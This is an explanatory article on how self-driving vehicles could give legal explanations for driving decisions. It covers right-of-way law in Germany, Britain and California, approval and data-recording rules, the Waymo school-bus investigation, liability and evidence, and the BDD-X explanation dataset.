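# Legal explanations for the decisions of self-driving vehicles

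## What counts as a legal reason for a driving decision

Legislatures wrote traffic law for human drivers, who can tell a police officer or a court afterwards why they stopped or went. A self-driving vehicle has no driver to do this, so some researchers have built driving systems that produce a *legal explanation*, a statement linking an action to the facts of the scene and to the rule that permits, requires or forbids it. For a car standing at a green light, the explanation might be that an oncoming vehicle has priority. The value of such an explanation depends partly on the law and partly on how the car reaches its decisions.

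### From sensors to steering

*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design of a self-driving system as a pipeline of perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go. The planner then picks a *trajectory*, a series of positions for the vehicle over the next few seconds, and the controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Researchers call the self-driving vehicle the *ego vehicle* to distinguish it from the other cars in the scene.

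If engineers write the planner by hand, the reasons for its decisions are fairly easy to recover. One rule might be "if a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, stop before it", and a log can show that the rule fired. The condition in such a rule is a *predicate*, a statement about the scene that is either true or false. But situations keep arising on the street that the rules don't cover. Yu and colleagues call rule-based planners brittle and hard to scale, because rules and exceptions pile up in open traffic.

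A learned planner is a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numerical weights. In one common form of training, developers adjust the weights until the network's trajectories resemble those in recordings of human driving. Human drivers stop for pedestrians in crosswalks, so the network comes to stop for them too. But it outputs only a list of positions, without reasons for them. No step in the calculation is labeled "pedestrian has priority", and the network may be reacting to the pedestrian, to the brake lights of the car in front, or to something else that tended to accompany stopping in the recordings.

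Language models can supply the missing words. A *multimodal language model* also takes in images or video, so a user can give it a dashcam picture and ask why a driver would stop there. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera input into both text and a driving action. Developers train some of these models on people's commentary about driving, and the resulting sentences can sound a lot like a driving instructor's. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how the decision was made, since a network can produce a plausible sentence and a sensible trajectory through largely separate processes. Speed is another problem. Yu and colleagues see an unresolved tension between the slow reasoning of language models and the need for vehicle control to react within milliseconds. A designer might get around this by letting a fast planner drive while a language model explains the driving, but the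 language model would then be explaining decisions it did not make.

The model also needs the law in force where and when the car is driving. One way to supply it is *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means looking up relevant documents and giving them to a language model before it answers. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a system at an intersection without signals would have to fetch the applicable right-of-way regulation and apply it to the cars actually present. In *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models*, Siddig and Georges (2026) instead train the law into the model. They parsed Germany's road traffic regulations into a graph of 554 nodes and 945 links and used it during training, so the model needs no lookup when it answers. Their best model scored 0.864, where 1 is perfect, at judging whether answers to questions about the regulations were correct. A model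 trained this way is probably harder to keep up to date, because replacing a document in a database is much easier than retraining a model. The German government amended the regulations as recently as January 2026.

### Priority as somebody else's duty

Most of the legal explanations that matter in traffic concern *right-of-way*, which is legal priority over another road user, who has a duty to yield. In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished two meanings that people confuse in the word "right". A claim is a right that somebody else act in a certain way, and it always comes with that person's duty to do so. A liberty is only the absence of a duty on one's own side. A driver alone on an empty road is at liberty to drive on, but nobody has a duty to make way. A driver with right-of-way has a claim against each road user who must yield.

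Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* of 2013 in the justice ministry's edition, set out both one driver's priority and the other's duty to wait. Under section 8, whoever comes from the right at crossings and junctions has priority. The other driver must show in good time, above all by keeping to a moderate speed, that they are going to wait. They may go on only after seeing that this will neither endanger nor substantially impede the one with priority. For turns, section 9 obliges the turning driver to let oncoming vehicles through, without using the term "priority".

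The Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, goes further. Its *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* states that the rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance". They advise drivers when to give way to others. By contrast, section 525 of the California Vehicle Code (2024) defines right-of-way as "the privilege of the immediate use of the highway". "Privilege" is also Hohfeld's term for a liberty, and a bare liberty would oblige nobody to wait, so the definition makes sense only together with the sections that impose duties to yield.

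This affects what a car should report. A waiting car can give its own duty to yield as a complete reason, but a car that is going needs more than the other party's duty, because a right to have others yield does not permit it to drive into them when they fail to. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2003), still requires a person with the right-of-way to use reasonable care to avoid an accident. Section 11 of Germany's StVO requires drivers to give up their priority when the traffic situation demands it, and lets them rely on someone else giving up priority only if the two have come to an understanding about it. In both California and Germany, "I had priority" is therefore an incomplete explanation for entering a junction.

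Exceptions also matter. One of the training questions that Siddig and Georges generated with language models is which vehicle has priority at an unmarked intersection, and the answer marked correct is the one from the right. Section 8 makes an exception for vehicles coming out of a field or forest track, so on a country road that answer could give priority to the wrong car.

### Describing, causing, justifying

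"The car is slowing" describes an action without giving a reason for it. "The car is slowing because a pedestrian stepped out" is a causal explanation because it names the event that triggered the braking, but it doesn't establish whether the car had to slow. A causal explanation can also be true when a car brakes unnecessarily, such as for a plastic bag.

A legal explanation has to state the facts, a *provision* (a single rule in a statute, regulation or official code) and a conclusion about the action, so that a reader can check each part. The conclusion is deduced from the other two. For example, if a provision requires drivers to yield under certain conditions, and those conditions hold, this driver must yield. "A pedestrian is crossing, so the car must wait" does not identify a rule that the reader could look up. A section number alone is not enough either, because the reader needs the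 stated facts to compare with the video.

The research literature mostly uses "explanation" more loosely. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) counts as an explanation any intelligible piece of information that serves as a reason, or part of one, for an outcome. This includes both causal and legal explanations. The literature also distinguishes explanations by the question they answer. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which answers to "why not?" helped people most in understanding a vehicle's behavior. Legal explanations often answer this question. For example, when a passenger wonders why the car isn't going at a green light, the natural answer is a rule that forbids it for the moment.

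### A left turn in Los Angeles

In this example, the ego vehicle has stopped at the line at an ordinary junction in Los Angeles, with its left indicator on. It faces a green light with no arrow, and no sign forbids the turn. An oncoming car is 130 feet away, travelling at 30 miles per hour, so it will reach the ego vehicle's path in about three seconds. The ego vehicle would need about four seconds to get clear. A pedestrian who started on the Walk signal is halfway across the marked crosswalk on the street the ego vehicle would enter.

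Section 21451 of the California Vehicle Code, as it stood in January 2023, allows a driver facing a circular green light to turn left but requires the driver to yield to "other traffic and to pedestrians lawfully within the intersection or an adjacent crosswalk". A car that explained a left turn by reporting only "the light is green" would leave out the duty to yield.

The duty toward the oncoming car is more specific. Section 21801 of the same code, whose text dates from 1993, requires a driver turning left to yield to every oncoming vehicle that is "close enough to constitute a hazard" at any point in the turn, and to keep yielding until the driver can turn with reasonable safety. The statute gives no distance or time. In *CACI No. 704. Left Turns (Veh. Code, § 21801)* (2025), the Judicial Council of California tells jurors that an approaching vehicle is a hazard if it is so near or so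 fast that a reasonably careful person would realize the danger of a collision. If the turn takes four seconds and the oncoming car will arrive in three, the car is clearly a hazard. Whether it would be one if it were six seconds away is arguable, so any threshold a programmer picks is an interpretation of the law.

Section 21950 of the code, also in its January 2023 version, requires drivers to yield to pedestrians crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection. Subdivision (c) also requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take all due care, by slowing down or doing whatever else is necessary. The word "lawfully" in section 21451 makes the pedestrian's signal relevant. If this pedestrian had stepped out against a red hand, the duty in section 21451 might not apply, but the duty of care would remain.

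A good system would then give an explanation along these lines:

> The vehicle is waiting to turn left. Its green light permits the turn, but section 21451(a) requires it to yield to other traffic and to pedestrians lawfully in the crosswalk. An oncoming car will reach the vehicle's path in about three seconds, before the vehicle could get out of its way. That car is close enough to be a hazard, so section 21801(a) also requires the vehicle to yield to it. A pedestrian is crossing on a Walk signal in the marked crosswalk that the vehicle would have to drive through, and section 21950(a) also requires the vehicle to yield to that pedestrian. The vehicle may turn when no approaching car is a hazard and the pedestrian is clear of its path.

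The correct explanation can change even while the vehicle stands still. Three seconds later, the oncoming car has passed, so section 21801 no longer requires the vehicle to wait, and the pedestrian is the only remaining reason. A system that still cited the oncoming car would then be wrong.

Under the second subdivision of section 21801, a driver who has yielded and signaled "may turn left", and the approaching drivers must then yield. In Hohfeld's terms, the turning driver has a liberty to turn and a claim that the approaching drivers yield. It would be risky to program a car to rely on that claim. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's instruction cite decisions from 1962 and 1990 under which a driver who has been waved through by drivers in one lane must still check the next lane.

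Naming the right provision can change who wins a case, as *Drury v. Ryan* shows. According to the California Court of Appeal (2025), Kathy Ryan turned left across three lanes after drivers in the first two let her through, and collided with Trisha Drury, who was in the third and had not yielded. The jury found Ryan not negligent. The law firm Horvitz & Levy reports in *Negligence per se instruction required where statute explicitly spells out the standard* (2025) that the appeal court reversed because the trial judge had read section 21801 to the jury but refused to instruct it on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence.

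The pedestrian makes relying on that claim even riskier, because the ego vehicle could start its turn in an adequate gap and then have to stop for the crosswalk with its rear in the oncoming lane. *Donnelly v. Peterson* (1968), in Justia's collection, concerned a similar dispute. The opinion criticized a jury instruction implying that if a driver properly began a left turn and then found her path unexpectedly blocked, an oncoming driver who collided with her had necessarily violated her right-of-way. The blockage might have surprised the oncoming driver just as much. A planner should therefore check the vehicle's duties to both the pedestrian and oncoming traffic before the vehicle enters the oncoming lane, and an explanation for going should mention both duties.

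### Law and good advice

That explanation rests entirely on *mandatory rules*, provisions whose breach is unlawful. Official driving manuals mix such rules with *safety guidelines*, advice on good driving that is not legally binding in itself. In the British Highway Code, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" signal a legal requirement, and breaking one is a criminal offence. Ignoring a "should" is not in itself grounds for prosecution, but a court may use it as evidence to establish liability. A system that discarded the guidelines would therefore omit information a judge might want.

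In California the two kinds are mostly in separate documents, but they can still differ. The DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers that pedestrians at intersections "always have the right-of-way". The statutes are narrower. Section 21950 forbids pedestrians to step suddenly into the path of a vehicle that is too close, and section 21451 requires a pedestrian setting off on a green light to yield to vehicles that were already lawfully in the intersection when the light changed. The handbook's version is probably the better habit for drivers, but it is wrong as a statement of law, and a language model that had retrieved the handbook instead of the code could easily repeat it as law.

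Guidelines also explain decisions that the statutes leave open. The California DMV advises drivers to give up their right-of-way when that will help prevent a collision. If the ego vehicle lets someone without the right-of-way cross first, a truthful explanation may well be that it followed this advice, and the explanation should identify it as advice.

How strictly the police enforce a rule is a separate matter. Since 2023, both pedestrian provisions have barred officers from stopping a pedestrian for a violation unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. The California Senate's *AB 2147 analysis* describes a bill with this aim. The underlying duties of pedestrians and drivers remain.

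### Lawful, correctly cited, faithful

Suppose the ego vehicle waits at the junction and displays its explanation. Someone who wants to test it has three questions to ask. Was the action lawful? Is the cited law the right one? And did the stated reason produce the action? An explanation that passes the last test is a *faithful explanation*, as opposed to one that merely sounds plausible. The answers can come apart in almost any combination:

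| At the junction | Lawful action? | Right provision? | Faithful reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle waits because of the oncoming car and cites the left-turn rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The vehicle waits because of the oncoming car and cites the general intersection rule | Yes | No | Yes, as to the facts |
| The vehicle cites the oncoming car and the left-turn rule, but its planner was copying a stopped car in the next lane | Yes | Yes | No |
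| The vehicle turns too early and reports, truthfully, that it judged the gap safe under the left-turn rule | No | Yes | Yes |

The wrong citation in the second row is an easy mistake to make, because section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code is the general provision on who yields at intersections, and a search for "intersection" and "yield" would probably find it. Its subdivision (e) excludes intersections with traffic signals and, separately, cases where one of two opposing vehicles is turning left. The Los Angeles example falls under both exclusions.

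Faithfulness matters because an investigator may use the explanation to predict what the vehicle will do next time. It does not affect whether the vehicle met its duty to yield, since that duty does not depend on motive. A driver who yields out of habit, without thinking of section 21801, has still yielded. But if the ego vehicle is really copying the car in the next lane, it may set off when that car does, even if traffic is coming the other way. An investigator who believed the explanation would have expected it to wait. The explanation reads the same in both cases, so the tester has to change the scene, for instance by removing the oncoming car, and see whether the vehicle still waits.

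## What regulators, investigators and courts need explained

An approval authority decides whether a type of vehicle may go on the road, an investigator works out why a particular vehicle went wrong, and a court decides who has to pay. A legal explanation could help with each of these tasks. But as of December 2026, none of the main approval regimes has a general requirement that a vehicle give reasons for ordinary decisions such as waiting to turn left. They require vehicles to obey traffic law and manufacturers to supply evidence of safety and record certain events. One line in the EU's rules on data recording comes closest to a duty to explain.

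### The European regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate within a predefined area or between fixed points, and automated valet parking. A single sentence in an annex sets out the duty to obey the law: the system "shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation".

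Authorities check this mainly by watching vehicles drive. They may use simulations, but they must also conduct or witness physical tests. These include junctions with and without traffic lights and with different rights of way, pedestrian crossings, roadworks, and police officers signalling the vehicle to stop. An examiner who sees a vehicle wait for oncoming traffic can record a pass without finding out why it waited.

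Unlike California's left-turn statute, the regulation sets numerical limits for yielding, which apply where traffic law has no more specific rule. A vehicle turning across oncoming traffic should not make anyone with right-of-way slow down. If dense traffic justifies a smaller gap, the regulation still sets a minimum, based on an oncoming driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 meters per second squared. At 30 miles per hour, that driver would need about 50 meters to stop, a distance the car would cover in 3.7 seconds at its original speed.

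The ego vehicle in the Los Angeles example needed four seconds to get clear. If an oncoming car were six seconds away when the turn began, it would be two seconds away when the turn ended, well below the European minimum of 3.7 seconds. A California jury might still find that turn reasonable. A manufacturer can also use other values if it documents its assumptions and shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. A system that cited the European minimum in an explanation would therefore be citing an approval criterion, not a rule of the road.

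The regulation also lists 17 kinds of event that the system must record, such as the start of emergency braking, a detected collision, a system failure or an aborted lane change. For each one, the system must store the date, time, position and software version, along with the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". This last requirement comes closest to a duty to explain, but the regulation does not define "reason". A manufacturer could probably satisfy it with a technical cause, such as a failed sensor that made the vehicle pull over. Yielding at a junction is not on the list, so a vehicle could take someone's right-of-way and leave no entry if no collision or emergency maneuver followed.

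Manufacturers do have to explain the design. They must document how each sensed variable affects the vehicle's behavior, and their safety analysis must cover how the system makes decisions in compliance with national traffic rules. The authority then spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable and logical, and whether the manufacturer has implemented it. These explanations cover how the system decides in general, so an investigator would learn little from them about a particular decision.

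The regulation became more important in March 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers of fully automated vehicles for valet parking. Until then, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year in the EU. The new regulation also added tests for valet parking. In one, another vehicle drives past just as the automated vehicle is about to leave its parking space, and the automated vehicle has to give way. Like the earlier tests, these assess only what the vehicle does.

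### The UN rules are not yet in force

A UN forum on vehicle standards has voted for what news outlets in June 2026 called the first global rules for driverless vehicles, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are in two separate texts, and neither took effect with the vote.

One is a global technical regulation that China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Each country has to bring it into its own law. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described the procedure in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), when the text was still a draft. Each party starts a national process to incorporate all or part of the regulation, and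 a party that finds it cannot do so gives notice of the reason.

The other text is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on July 30. It will be adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object by then, so it is still a draft in early December. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date, which fits that timetable if too few governments object to block it.

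Both texts center on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm blog post, reports that the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that the system must comply with traffic laws. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements. In March, the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety case, company safety processes and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This leaves more room for legal explanations than a fixed list of tests would, because a manufacturer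 could submit them as evidence, though it does not have to.

The UN rules also provide for a data recorder. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make the recorded data retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organization TRL, explains how such data can be used to reconstruct incidents. The data can show whether a person or the system was in control, whether the system followed its fallback procedure, and when it braked or signaled, but an investigator would have to infer why the vehicle braked.

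### Britain, California and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorize vehicles that can drive themselves "safely and legally". A vehicle meets the legal part of this test if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Because the test concerns performance over many trips, the government could authorize a vehicle that occasionally breaks the law. It could also refuse one that often does, even if the vehicle explains each breach perfectly. Ministers must also issue a statement of safety principles, which aims to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act lets the government require data sharing and makes it an offense for the responsible companies to give false information relevant to safety, so a company would have good reason to check a legal explanation before submitting it. In 2025, the government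 said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

In California, a manufacturer that wants to deploy driverless cars has to certify that they are designed to obey the Vehicle Code. State law also requires a recorder that keeps the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. Because traffic tickets go to drivers, police officers had no obvious way to cite a driverless car. Since July 2026, they have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer has to pass on to the DMV. The notice states the alleged violation. A manufacturer that disputed it would want to give the facts and the legal provision behind the car's decision, although the statute does not require it to do so.

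China began a pilot program for approving automated vehicles in 2023 and has since drafted a mandatory national standard. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reported in June that the draft was complete and going through approval. China also has a mandatory standard for the data recorders in automated vehicles. Chinese researchers have developed an unusually detailed method for testing whether vehicles obey traffic law, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2025). The method divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 evaluation criteria, and uses simulation, closed test sites and public roads. Examiners who apply that many criteria will probably want software to judge each drive against the rules, and that software could also produce legal explanations.

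| Regime | Must the vehicle obey traffic law? | Test evidence? | Recorded data? | Reasons for individual decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force | Yes | Yes, including physical tests | Yes, for 17 kinds of event | Only a "reason for the occurrence" for those events |
| UN Regulation No. 185, still a draft | Yes | Yes, as part of the safety case | Yes | No general duty |
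| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not fully in force | The risk of infractions must be acceptably low | Left to detailed rules | Left to detailed rules | No |
| California, in force | The manufacturer certifies that it will | Yes, before deployment | Yes, before collisions | No |
| China, standard awaiting approval in June 2026 | Yes, under the proposed test method | Yes | Yes, under a separate standard | Not part of the test method |

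Article 2(2) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems in products covered by the vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, including its transparency and record-keeping duties for high-risk systems. The Act instead amends those approval laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles. This could still lead to a duty to explain a vehicle's decisions, but the duty would come through a new vehicle regulation.

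Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions that an organization takes about them with the help of certain listed AI systems, for example when a bank refuses a loan. People sometimes cite it as if it covered all AI, but a pedestrian could not use it to find out why a car failed to yield.

### Would explanations make approval easier?

The companies that sell rule-based software are among those who argue that it would. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026), a trade magazine article, presents the argument. It describes a partnership between Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung Electronics company that makes the reasoning engine RDFox. The partners turn traffic legislation into machine-readable rules and continuously check the vehicle's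 behavior against them. Both would profit if regulators came to expect this kind of evidence.

The argument for a rule engine starts from the claim that manufacturers must now show that every decision is logical, traceable and compliant with local traffic law. Conventional machine-learning systems struggle to provide such proof, which Larkin counts among the biggest barriers to self-driving vehicles. A rule engine would remove this barrier because it provides "deterministic evidence" of why the vehicle made each decision.

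The first step is doubtful, because the European regulation requires compliance with traffic law and a convincing safety argument, but not a proof for every decision. Under the UN texts and the British Act, a system is also judged on its overall safety. So a learned system's inability to explain each decision would not by itself keep it off the road.

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), an analysis of the European regulation, supports the same view. It examines how regulators can certify systems whose behavior nobody can fully inspect in advance. Eriksson finds that, under the regulation, they restrict where the vehicles operate, test their overall behavior in scenarios instead of the mechanisms of specific components, and shift much of the scrutiny to public roads after approval. Eriksson argues that this makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment, and that type approval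 never resolves the uncertainty. If examiners judge a vehicle by its behavior, a manufacturer gains little at the approval stage by explaining the mechanism behind it.

The regulation does cover mechanisms to some extent, though. Examiners also simulate faults in individual units to see how the system reacts, and the design documents have to cover decision-making. A manufacturer could describe a planner that actually uses explicit traffic rules more easily than a large neural network. Adding a separate checker that writes legal explanations for the network's decisions would not make the network any easier to describe.

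Such a checker could still save work by going through thousands of simulated drives and flagging the ones that broke a rule. The results would be useful compliance evidence even if nobody read the explanations. But "deterministic" only means that the same inputs always produce the same result. If a programmer has misread the statute, or the perception software has missed a pedestrian, the engine will be wrong in the same way every time.

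The case for legal explanations is stronger after a vehicle is approved than before. If Eriksson is right that regulators now rely heavily on monitoring vehicles in service, they will need to interpret many incidents, and a record of the rule each vehicle applied could help them do so faster. An American investigation into driverless taxis shows how this might work.

### Waymo and the school buses

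No US federal agency approves a driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate if it suspects a safety defect. In October 2025, it opened an investigation, PE25-013, into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. A video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo car driving around a school bus that was letting children off, with its red lights flashing and stop arm out.

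NHTSA wanted to know how well Waymo's system followed the laws on stopped school buses and how often it broke them. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar cases, some of which happened after Waymo had told the district about software changes. In December, NHTSA sent Waymo a formal request for more information.

Waymo said publicly that the bus in Atlanta was partly blocking a driveway that the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from that angle. It explained the wider pattern by citing a software fault it had found, which contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. In December 2025 it filed a recall, 25E-084, to update the software on about 3,000 vehicles.

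In the first answer, the car lacked a fact that the law makes decisive, while in the second it reacted to the bus but then went anyway. Texas law helps show what could have gone wrong in the second case. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires a driver to stop before reaching a school bus that is displaying its signal. The driver may go on only when the bus moves off, the bus driver waves them on, or the signal stops. A driver on a highway with separate roadways doesn't have to stop for a bus on the other one.

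A car that stopped for a school bus and then drove on might have lost track of the flashing lights or misidentified the bus as being on a separate roadway. It might have handled the bus's stop arm like an ordinary stop sign, where a driver may continue after stopping if the way is clear. Or a remote worker might have wrongly told it that the signal was off. These errors look the same from the outside but need different repairs.

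A sensor log would show Waymo's engineers what was in front of the cameras. To find out how the car's software interpreted the scene, they would also need the system's internal data or a replay of the log through the same version of the software. A stored legal explanation would have given NHTSA a starting point without the replay. It might have read: "School bus stopped ahead. Signal judged inactive. Section 545.066 does not require a stop. Proceeding." An investigator could compare "Signal judged inactive" with the video from the bus and see immediately that the judgment was wrong.

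With the Austin cases in this form, NHTSA could also have sorted them by the condition the cars got wrong, and checked after the recall whether they were still getting it wrong. It could have asked for every occasion on which a car evaluated the school-bus rule and then drove on, including those nobody reported. That would help fill a gap in the federal crash-reporting order, which does not cover a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone.

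However, the record would be least useful where perception failed completely. A car that mistook the bus for a parked truck would have had no reason to consider the school-bus rule, and its explanation would have been about overtaking a stationary vehicle. Someone would still have needed outside footage to discover the mistake. Even a perfect explanation would not have made the cars' driving lawful, and regulators mainly want the behavior to change. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Department of Transportation urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances.

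### What lawyers need after an accident

Lawyers use explanations differently, because they must connect what a car did to somebody's injury and then to somebody's fault. *What to Explain and How* (Xu, Zhan and Taylor, 2024) reviews the literature on the explanations lawyers need. A keyword search returned 1,178 papers, and the reviewers analyzed 31 of them in depth: 15 on what legal explanations in self-driving cases require and 16 on what language models can do in legal work. None of the papers they found dealt directly with language models that explain self-driving accidents to lawyers, so the reviewers had to combine work from neighboring fields.

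According to the review, a victim's lawyer needs to know how the car works, under what conditions it might malfunction, and whether it has design flaws or a history of similar failures. The parties' own accounts also matter because they supply context missing from the vehicle's data. Lawyers expect explanations to be accurate, relevant to the legal question, free of bias and faithful to the system's reasoning.

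A legal explanation of one decision can show that the car detected an oncoming vehicle and applied the left-turn rule, but not that the manufacturer knew about 20 earlier failures, which may be worth more to a claimant. To prove what the manufacturer knew, the lawyer needs many records, along with the company's test results and internal reports.

Xu and colleagues found no paper showing significant progress in the accuracy and faithfulness of language models, both of which they considered very important. They warned that models invent plausible answers and may apply general principles that don't match local law. The review dates from October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so its assessment of them is out of date. Its list of needs should stay relevant for longer, but it is based on published papers, and interviews with lawyers who have handled such cases might well produce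 a different list.

### Why a manufacturer's own explanation is weak evidence

Suppose that after a collision a manufacturer produces a statement from its own system: "The vehicle proceeded because no approaching car was close enough to be a hazard." One problem is that the manufacturer has an obvious interest in the outcome. Another is that the explanation draws on the same perception data as the driving decision. If the software missed a motorcycle, the car would have turned in front of it, and the explanation would have described the road as empty because of the same error. The explanation may also misstate what triggered the turn.

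A court could give the statement more weight if outsiders could check it. They would need the raw sensor data to see whether the road was empty, and a way to rerun the software on that data to see whether it makes the same decision. They would also need some assurance that nobody had edited the record, and the European regulation already requires protection against manipulation. To test whether the stated reason affected the decision, they would need to be able to change the scene in the replay.

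US federal evidence rules already let a party authenticate a system's output by showing that its process produces accurate results. Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary's rules committee published in August 2025, would also require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. A manufacturer that relied on its car's explanation would then have to show that the method used to produce it was reliable.

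An explanation that hurts the manufacturer's case is more persuasive than one that helps it. If the stored record reads "pedestrian in crosswalk, proceeding", nobody will suspect the company of inventing it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep such records brief or vague, which is an argument for having regulators specify what the records must contain.

Independent access to the data matters as much as its contents. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that the EU should create a road safety agency to collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings. Without such an agency, the manufacturer may be the only party able to test its own explanation.

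### Who is liable when nobody drives

The explanation needed depends on the country and the kind of liability. In Britain, the person in the driving seat of an authorized vehicle will generally not be criminally liable for how it drives itself. The company that holds the authorization answers to the regulator instead. For injuries, a 2018 act requires the insurer to pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle liable for injuries regardless of fault, whether or not a human was driving.

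Under such rules, an injured pedestrian may be paid without any explanation of the car's decision. The explanation matters later, when the insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer and has to show that the system was defective. In the United States, claimants more often have to prove negligence or a defect themselves, so they may need the explanation from the start. As *Drury v. Ryan* showed for a human driver, the provision at issue can decide such a case.

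The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help claimants who can't inspect how the system works. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A stored legal explanation would be an obvious piece of evidence to request.

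European approval law makes the manufacturer responsible for the safety of the driving system throughout its life, but it doesn't settle who is criminally liable if the system kills someone. The article *Regulating driving automation in the EU* argues that EU lawmakers have concentrated on technical standards and left that question open, and it proposes a way to allocate criminal liability when an AI system is driving. A legal explanation could identify the rule that the car broke, but it could not determine which engineer, manager or company should answer for the breach.

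### What a usable record must contain

The European event record already includes a time, a position and a software version. An investigator or court would need more than that to check a legal explanation:

- **The facts relied on.** The record should give measured values, such as an oncoming car 130 feet away at 30 miles per hour, with a link to the sensor data behind them. Any answer from a remote worker belongs here too.
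- **The provision and its version.** This means the jurisdiction, the exact subdivision and the text in force that day. Traffic law changes over time, so a section number alone could point to the wrong wording.
- **The rejected alternatives.** These are the provisions that the system considered and set aside, and the actions that it decided against, each with the condition that ruled it out. In the school-bus cases, this is where "signal judged inactive" would have appeared.
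- **The time of the decision.** The European regulation tolerates an error of one second, in which a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 meters. A record of who had priority at a junction needs to be more precise.
- **The software version.** It should cover the planner, the perception software, the encoded traffic rules and whatever program wrote the explanation, because a change to any of them could make a replay come out differently.

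## Explanations learned from human driving commentary

The most direct way to get explanations from a car is to collect driving videos, have people write down why the driver acted, and train a model to write similar sentences. Nobody has to program traffic rules, because if enough videos of cars stopping at red lights come with the words "because the light is red", the model learns to write them when a video shows a red light. But the model also learns to leave out whatever the writers left out, and nobody asked the writers for the best-known dataset to cite the law.

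### The BDD-X dataset

That dataset is Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), which Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). It contains 6,984 dashcam videos, 77 hours in all, showing more than 26,000 actions such as stopping, turning or changing lanes.

Kim and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, write the reasons instead of the drivers. They selected workers who knew American driving rules. Each worker watched a video, imagined being a driving instructor, and typed what the driver did into one box and why into another. For example, the action "The car is moving into the left lane" has the justification "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

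That is a sensible causal explanation. But as in the Waymo cases, the law depends on whether the bus had its signal on, which the sentence leaves out.

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the reasons their workers gave were rationalizations after the fact. An observer can see a red light and infer why the driver stopped, but can't know what the driver was thinking. Recordings of drivers' own commentary come closer to the drivers' actual reasons. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) used 9.5 hours of London driving with live spoken commentary, but its explanations drew on a vocabulary of only 34 words, which gives little scope for citing statutes. Even a human driver's true reasons are not the reasons of the network that learns to imitate them.

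Many BDD-X videos also show ordinary scenes, such as highway driving, with nothing worth explaining, according to *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020). *X-Blocks* (2026), an analysis of the language in the dataset's explanations, counted an average of 13.8 words for the action and reason together, compared with about 120 for the legal explanation of the Los Angeles left turn.

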